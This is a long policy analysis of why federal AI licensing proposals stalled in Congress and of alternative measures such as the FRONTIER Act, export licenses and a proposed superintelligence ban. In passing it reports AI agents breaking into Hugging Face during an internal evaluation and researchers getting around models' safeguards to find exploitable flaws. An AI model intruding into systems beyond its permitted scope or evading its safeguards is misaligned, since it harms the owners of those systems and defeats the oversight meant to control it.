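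This affects ControlAI's plan, which would model the regulator's leadership on the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Congress could still write those rules, but the president could probably fire a commissioner who voted to refuse a license to a favored company or to grant one to a company the president disliked. Blumenthal and Hawley's "independent oversight body" would have the same weakness if they meant independence from the president, though it could still be independent of the industry. The problem would hardly affect the Romney group's bill, because it put the office in the Department of Commerce. ControlAI accepts that Congress might choose a department too.

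Some people will see removal at will as an improvement. The majority argued that anyone who exercises executive power has to answer to the president, whom voters elect. The practical concern is that licensing gives officials unusual power over individual companies, and removal at will makes it easier for a president to use that power for political ends.

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over such agencies, including requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or votes from both parties. These requirements need care in a licensing law because an agency with too few members to act can't issue licenses, so a dispute over nominations could stop every new frontier model. At the FTC, the same shortage reduces enforcement instead. Congress could avoid this problem by letting a model go ahead if the agency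 hasn't decided by a deadline, but then a president could weaken the law by leaving seats empty.

Clear standards and quick court review would probably protect applicants better than any arrangement of commissioners. They would make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company, and would help the law survive a First Amendment challenge. They would do less to stop a president who wanted every application approved, because a developer that gets its license has no reason to sue. Congress would have to let someone else challenge the approval, and the courts would have to accept that the challenger had enough at stake to sue.

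## Why was none of the proposals enacted?

Congress never voted on the four licensing proposals because none of them was a bill. Altman made his request in testimony, Microsoft published a blueprint, and the two groups of senators released frameworks. Nobody turned these proposals into a licensing bill. Both groups of senators later wrote milder bills that left out the license, but Congress didn't pass those either.

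Writing a licensing proposal into a bill would not have been enough to get it enacted. Warren and Graham's 2023 bill would have required the largest online platforms to get a license, and Congress did not enact it either.

### What happened in Congress

Senate leaders handled AI through the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran it with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In 2023 the group organized three briefings for senators and nine forums with more than 150 experts. Altman and Smith attended the first forum on September 13, the day after Smith endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's plan. In April 2024 Romney and his colleagues sent their framework to the group's four leaders. Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer’s AI working group* (2024) describes it as a call for the group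 to deal with extreme risks.

The working group published its policy roadmap on May 15, 2024, two days before Romney's group stopped taking comments. The roadmap does not recommend licensing. Its closest recommendation is that Senate committees work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation." The four leaders also encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but left both decisions to the companies.

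Some of the roadmap would have suited a licensing law. The leaders preferred rules based on what a model can do, as Altman had, with substitute measures where tests were not good enough. They also asked committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear secrets. That could be stricter than a license, since a developer can't sell a classified model to the public. But these were topics for study. The leaders were much more definite about spending, and endorsed at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense.

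Lawyers and advocates quickly concluded that no comprehensive AI law was coming. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) said that the Senate's AI roadmap doesn't "even contemplate" such a law, in contrast to Europe's approach. Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) judged one unlikely in that Congress. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) complained that "the roadmap has no destination."

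The roadmap postponed licensing more than it rejected it. This made little practical difference because the committees had less than eight months before the Congress ended, with a presidential election in between.

Romney introduced his group's bill on December 19, 2024, 15 days before that Congress ended and he retired, so it had no realistic chance of passing. He seems to have known this. In the announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, he called the bill "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. The group lost its leader when Romney retired, but the other four sponsors stayed in the Senate.

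Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2025 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, where they had held their 2023 hearings. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, had spent the year arguing against rules of this kind.

### Nobody agreed on who should be in charge

At different times, the sponsors wanted to put a new agency, the Energy Department or the Commerce Department in charge. Licensing requires an early decision on this, because an agency has to receive the applications.

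Congress also had trouble deciding which of its committees should write the law. The working group wrote in its roadmap that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee," and asked the committees to cooperate and agree on definitions.

The House had the same problem two years later. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They split most of it into 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

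This explains delay well, but it doesn't explain why licensing in particular failed, since the same committees held up bills on teacher training and research funding. Congress can also get around the problem when its leaders want to. In late 2026 lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported the idea. No party leader made a similar effort for licensing.

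### Did Biden's executive order make a law seem less urgent?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above the compute threshold, how they protected a model's weights, and how it performed in safety tests, but they did not need anyone's approval.

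The order therefore provided part of what the licensing proposals were meant to achieve. The government would at least learn about the most capable models, and senators could reasonably wait to see what it found. The roadmap partly reflects this approach, since it asks the executive branch to send Congress the results of its AI studies and tells committees to review forthcoming agency reports on several subjects.

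However, there is little evidence that the order stopped anyone from proposing a license. Romney's group borrowed its threshold and proposed stricter requirements. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duties. If those duties had been the main reason Congress held back, licensing should have become more popular after they ended. Instead, the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced eight months later did not include a license. This is weak evidence, though, because Trump was also unlikely to sign a stricter law.

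The order may have done more harm to licensing by associating frontier safety rules with Biden. At a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Cruz said that the order "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and had prepared the way for audits, risk assessments and "regulatory certifications" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Graham and Hawley could support a licensing body in 2023 without defending anything Biden had done, but by 2025 their colleagues had a partisan reason to object.

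### The new administration and the fight over state laws

Trump made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI innovation. Cruz wanted Congress to repeat its light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, and he blamed Europe's slower economic growth partly on its rules for technology. He promised a bill for a regulatory sandbox that would "prevent needless state overregulation." He distrusted even voluntary standards, which he called a "code word for regulation," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

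This opposition best explains why nobody revived licensing in 2025, but it can't explain the earlier failure. The working group left licensing out of its roadmap, and Romney's group dropped it from their bill, while Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans held the House at the time, so a licensing bill would have needed Republican votes, but none got far enough to show whether it could win them.

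From the spring of 2025, Congress spent much of its time on preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal one. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Almost no senator would defend the ban in that form, but those who voted to remove it did not necessarily support licensing, since a senator who wants to protect a state's right to regulate AI may not want a federal agency to do it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them.

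The dispute continued in 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the ban would cover California's law on disclosing training data. Saxena reports that the ban drew more opposition than any other part of the draft. Lau and colleagues cite Politico reporting that by November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

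The idea of preempting state AI laws came up too late to explain why the licensing proposals stalled in 2024, but it probably made a license less likely afterward by changing what Congress was bargaining over. The obvious compromise would give developers one national rulebook in place of many state ones, and give safety advocates federal rules at least as strict as the best state laws. No state requires a license for frontier models, so a federal law can meet that standard without requiring one.

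### How OpenAI changed its position

Two years after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told the Commerce Committee that prior approval would be "disastrous."

News reports differ on what Altman was rejecting. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) says he meant government approval of models, while Lima-Strong says he meant proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Government approval seems more likely, since OpenAI was already testing its own models. In either case, he was rejecting something he had asked for in 2023.

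He didn't oppose all rules. He told the senators that "of course there need to be some guardrails," and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST should set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three executives said yes.

By 2026 OpenAI wanted binding federal rules again. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. On September 9, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A few days later he endorsed the part of the FRONTIER Act that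 would require independent reviews of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind.

None of this includes a license. OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that CAISI's job would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments."

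| | May 2023 | May 2025 | June–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal safety rules | Mandatory | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" | Mandatory for the few developers at the frontier |
| Testing before release | Developers have to pass set tests | Not specified; NIST standards "can be helpful" | CAISI has to evaluate the most capable models |
| Government power to stop a release | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license | No; prior approval would be "disastrous" | No; the developer decides |
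| If the agency is slow | Not specified | Not specified | The developer may release the model without penalty |

Letting a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline would prevent the indefinite delay that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might allow. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded that the evaluation would restrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If Congress gave CAISI too few staff, a developer could wait for the deadline to pass and release the model without a completed evaluation.

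Lehane went further than the blueprint in one respect, because he wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. A government that could enforce such standards would have more power than most licensing agencies. But Lehane didn't explain who would enforce them, and the only binding federal scheme he described was the one in the blueprint. He didn't ask Congress to require the alignment test that OpenAI now runs before wider internal use of a model.

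He left open the possibility that OpenAI would accept something stricter. He wrote that the company expected to support serious bills "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed."

### Why did OpenAI change its mind?

OpenAI may have changed its tone in response to politics. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guessed that in 2025 Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes." Other companies changed their tone around the same time. In March, Axios (2025) reported that the leading AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China.

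OpenAI had also changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reports that by the summer of 2024 half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. By the time of the hearing, nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales, and Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. But the hearing was about competition with China, as Goldman notes, so Altman was answering different questions than in 2023.

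Licensing had probably also become a greater risk to OpenAI's business. Altman had proposed it only for future models, and by 2025 OpenAI was closer to building models that might have needed a license. It could have lost customers if a license was delayed.

Lehane wrote that the "recent jump in capabilities" had led OpenAI to support some California bills that it hadn't endorsed before. That is believable after the events of the summer. But the company was also under pressure after the Hugging Face intrusion, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to want one predictable set of national rules. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 3 supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists (OpenAI (2026)).

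### What Brad Smith said in 2025

Smith testified alongside Altman on May 8, 2025. In his opening statement, he asked for more innovation, faster adoption of AI, and the right approach to exports. He wanted more electricians, quicker permits and better education. He did not mention licensing, which he had called "indispensable" in some high-risk cases 20 months earlier.

He favored standards more than Altman did. He answered yes to Cantwell's question about NIST, but added that industry usually develops standards before NIST adopts them. PBS reported that all four executives urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects, and Axios (2025) summed up their message as minimal regulation and maximum government support.

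Microsoft's support for licensing seems to have faded without a public reversal like Altman's. The company had already narrowed the idea in its March 2024 comments to the Commerce Department.

The loss of industry support mattered less than the contrast between Altman's two appearances suggests. In 2023 and early 2024, the heads of two of the most important AI companies publicly supported licensing, and Congress still didn't enact it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December, but by early December no frontier safety law had passed. Companies' support has not been enough to get even mild rules through Congress. Their opposition in 2025 did make licensing easier to reject, because senators who disliked it could now quote Altman, who had proposed it. But Cruz had little need to quote Altman. At Altman's 2025 hearing, he said that many in the industry had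 "foolishly" supported rules of this kind.

### What the states enacted

After the federal licensing proposals stalled, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) passed laws on frontier AI that don't require a license. According to OpenAI's agenda, all three emphasize transparency, public reporting about catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for developers that don't comply.

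In September 2026 California added two laws about who checks AI systems. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for designating organizations as qualified to assess AI risks. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that the law doesn't by itself require developers to hire these organizations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. California will therefore require auditors, but not developers, to qualify before they start work.

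Licensing seems to have been an obstacle in the states, but it doesn't explain Congress's inaction well. State legislators were able to pass a law once they dropped licensing and required developers only to publish, report and open their records, and OpenAI supported all three requirements. If licensing had been the only obstacle in Congress, it should have passed something like SB 53 by now, but it hasn't enacted even these milder duties.

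There are other differences between the states and Congress that could explain the result:

- Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states. Congress was divided in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans controlled it for the next two years.
- States are poorly placed to run a licensing system. Testing a model for help with nuclear or cyber weapons can require classified information, which the federal government holds. State legislators may have left licensing out because they couldn't administer it.
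- The state laws came later, when legislators had seen more capable models and more accidents.

California's earlier attempt suggests that developers and governors resist the power to block a model's release, even when a bill requires no license. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which had no licensing requirement but would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The Romney group's bill also required no license but would have let the Commerce Department prohibit a release, and it did not advance.

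Judging by the state comparison, a licensing law would probably have been harder to pass than a disclosure law, because licensing gives the government more power over a company's products. But proposals that dropped the license still faced the other obstacles in Congress.

### What the 2026 election changed

In September 2026 several AI executives called for a slower pace of development, and Trump dismissed them. On September 14 he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reports, but the House left without acting.

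Some Republicans were moving toward regulation by then. Cruz was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar to revise a 2023 AI safety bill. Politico, as cited by WLRN, reported that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models. Supporting such a liability rule would be a big change for Cruz, but developers could still release models without prior approval.

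On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two issues, however, and a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about licensing AI models.

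The new majorities take office in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029. A licensing bill would have to clear these hurdles:

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
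| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators might plausibly vote for a moderate AI safety bill, given that Hawley has already sponsored one and Moran helped write another. Overriding a veto would be much harder. These vote counts also depend on every Democrat voting for a license, and there is no sign that they all would. The new Democratic agenda that Lau and colleagues describe consists mostly of investigations into Nvidia, AI companies' safety incidents and the government's use of AI for surveillance. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt catastrophically risky models, which is closer to a suspension power than a license. Sanders and Jayapal have proposed licenses, but the frontier safety bill that Trahan is rewriting doesn't include one.

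Investigations will be much easier than legislation, because a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. The Senate had little public evidence about dangerous models in 2023 and 2024, and a committee that obtained the companies' own incident reports could give the next sponsors of a licensing bill a better case.

The dispute over jurisdiction has also returned. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. But Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their powers. On December 1 Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

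Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now have 30 governors. But the three states that have passed frontier AI laws did so under full Democratic control, and none of them required a license.

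## How else can the US government stop a dangerous model?

In 2026 the US government set up voluntary testing for frontier models and, for 18 days, required export licenses for two of them. Members of Congress proposed outside audits with an emergency stop, a power to block releases, and a ban on advanced development until a regulator exists.

A license makes the developer wait for approval, generally makes the developer prove that it qualifies, and lets the government refuse. Measured against those three features, the alternatives differ a great deal:

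| Measure | Does the model wait for approval? | Who has to prove what? | Can the government stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing (Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord) | No | Nobody has to prove anything to the government | No |
| Export license (Commerce Department letter, June 2026) | Yes, before any foreign national gets access | The developer has to satisfy the Commerce Secretary, without a published standard | Yes, even after the release |
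| Audits with an emergency stop (FRONTIER Act) | No | The Commerce Secretary has to show evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for limited periods |
| Power to block a release (Senate draft) | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes |
| Ban until an agency exists (Sanders–Casar bill) | Yes, and the developer has to wait for the agency first | Probably the developer, in a review that the agency would design | Yes |

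### Voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Altman had told the Senate he preferred this kind of capability threshold to a compute threshold. The test covers only cyber risk, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

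A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. The order gives officials no power to delay the release, even if the developer declines or the model does alarmingly well on the hacking test. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

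Some administration officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI." The clause that rules out this approach limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. It doesn't stop them from requiring a license under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the order. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* therefore slightly overstates the clause's reach when it concludes that the order explicitly forbids an "FDA for AI."

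The testing may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. On June 26 another developer, evidently OpenAI, said it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company called this a "short-term step." It could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to turn off two of its most powerful models for all users.

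The government has kept the details of the framework private. Officials discussed it with the leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, and smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). On September 9 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on a published one. It is harder to see why the government should keep the procedure secret, including how long a review takes and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

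The order may do more good by helping defenders. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Restricting a model only gives defenders more time to prepare, and these organizations are the least able to prepare on their own.

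The White House accord of September 29 is broader but equally voluntary. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

- controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
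- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The controls are also supposed to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in "unintended ways." This addresses autonomous intrusion more directly than any of the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Under the accord, if an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the company still decides whether to release the model. The signers accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

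### Export licenses

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Reuters (2026) saw a copy of the letter, and Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, answered questions about it at a House hearing in July.

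Anthropic needed a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the US. Americans could still legally use both models. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners on short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30.

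Lutnick's stated reason for the letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, but cyber risk seems to have prompted it. According to Mayer Brown, which cites public reporting, a US company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon and reports the administration's claim that Anthropic did not respond seriously.

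This was a real license, and the only measure in the table that has taken a frontier model off the market. But it lacked most of what makes a licensing system fair. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and Axios found it unclear how the company had resolved the concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time." Other departments did not review the decision, and Kessler told the House that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

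The legal basis was also doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign national. But the firm thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern some factual support.

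In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Because Lutnick withdrew the requirement so quickly, the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose it.

Export licenses are also a poor way to stop a release within the US. The June letter stopped one only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. If developers learn to verify nationality, a similar letter would leave American customers with access, some of whom could be criminals. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a rule identifying the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a license, but the rule would still apply only to exports.

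### Audits with an emergency stop

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, would license auditors instead of models. Its main duties depend on a developer's size. The text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), measures revenue and AI spending over three years:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
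| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outsider each year to check that it follows the plan, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough |

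A large developer would have to register to develop or run a frontier model, but this would only require filing a form and paying a fee. The government could not reject a developer on the grounds that its model was dangerous. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, a small amount for a company with $1 billion in AI spending.

The rules for auditors would be much more like the licensing systems of 2023. They would apply to a new under secretary of commerce, prove that they were independent of the AI industry, and explain their methods. The under secretary could revoke the license of an auditor that approved inadequate safeguards. This answers part of the objection to letting developers choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor would risk its business.

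An auditor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a test similar to the one Marcus proposed to the Senate. The auditor would report at least every six months. After an unfavorable report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the auditor's recommendations. The bill would impose a fine for not responding, but it has no express penalty for responding and then doing too little.

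For a more urgent danger, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
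3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

If the developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took all 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order based on the same facts.

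However, the government's burden of proof is lighter than it appears. The Secretary, or an officer he chooses, would run the hearing on the Secretary's own order. A court could later overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order, but it could not substitute its own view of the danger. So the developer could proceed until the government acted, but would then have a hard time winning.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers two kinds of cyber harm. A model can qualify by helping someone create or use a cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In either case, the foreseeable result must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 200 hospitals and did $10 million of damage to each, the total would be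 $2 billion, but the Secretary would have to show that the attacks were one incident.

An emergency order could apply to particular users or means of access, so the Secretary could leave a hacking model available to vetted defenders, much as the Romney group's tiered license would have. The order would also cover modified versions of the restricted model and new models trained substantially on its output.

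Open weights would still limit what an order can do. Developers in the lowest group could publish their report and the weights at the same time, so the Secretary might learn of the model too late. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The audits should give earlier warning about the very large developers.

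Another flaw in the compute threshold is that the under secretary could raise it but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with fewer operations. The bill's requirement to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" would help little if those advances called for a lower threshold.

The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage informal pressure and improvised export controls, but it might not discourage another letter like the one in June, since Lutnick gave a different reason for that letter. If Congress later passed a licensing law, the law would have to refer expressly to this section of the FRONTIER Act to let an agency refuse a license because of such a risk.

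*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the bill for providing no money beyond registration fees. The under secretary would have to write the rules, license the auditors, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Romney's 2024 bill did authorize a budget for its office. The FRONTIER Act's three main sets of rules would also be due within 180 days, a short deadline for an office that doesn't exist yet.

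The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Trahan's planned revision would expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with few people involved. Nothing in Politico's account, as Lau and colleagues relay it, suggests that she would make developers wait for approval. In November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate proposal.

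Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act contains a narrower emergency power than the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act on a risk before anyone was hurt.

### Blocking a release

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The bill would also place a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision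 to block its model.

The bill would create a license in practice if developers had to submit each model and wait for an answer. If they could release a model until the government objected, the government would only have a power to prohibit models, and open weights would escape its control in the same way as under Romney's bill. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

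They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That choice would largely determine how useful the power was, because officials who could read only a developer's own results would have trouble proving that its model was unsafe. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would test and verify the models.

It is unclear whether hacking would be a reason to block a model. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not published any text by September 14.

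Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act is milder than the Senate draft, judging by Crowell & Moring's description. Warner proposed it in July as part of a wider AI framework. NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models, but the law firm mentions no power to stop a release. The act would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. This ban might have some effect on tools that criminals sell, but people can often bypass a model's safeguards with just a cleverly worded request.

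### A ban until an agency exists

Sanders and Casar have proposed stopping advanced AI development until the government has a regulator ready to supervise it. They announced the plan on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Crowell & Moring reports that they introduced the bill in both houses that month.

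The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, as Marcus had wanted in 2023. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), development could resume once the agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill comes closest of the current measures to reviving the licensing agency proposed in 2023, but it is much stricter, since none of the four earlier proposals would have halted development while the government set up the agency.

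A president who dislikes a regulator can normally weaken it by leaving its top jobs empty. Under the pause, that delay would hurt AI companies, because they would have to stay idle until somebody filled those jobs and wrote the rules. They would then have a strong reason to want the agency set up quickly, and perhaps to accept one with too few experts.

Superintelligence would remain illegal even after the pause. In the summary, the term covers AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorization. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra might already qualify if that ability alone were enough, but the ban might apply only to future systems if a model had to meet several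 criteria.

The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. This would be difficult because removing the necessary skills would also prevent defenders from using the model for them, while someone who stole the model could undo training that only taught it to refuse.

A company that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty," which presumably means forced dissolution. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the bill, planned a related bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.

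### Cyber harm and internal testing

The Hugging Face intrusion is a useful test of these measures because it happened during an internal evaluation, before any release.

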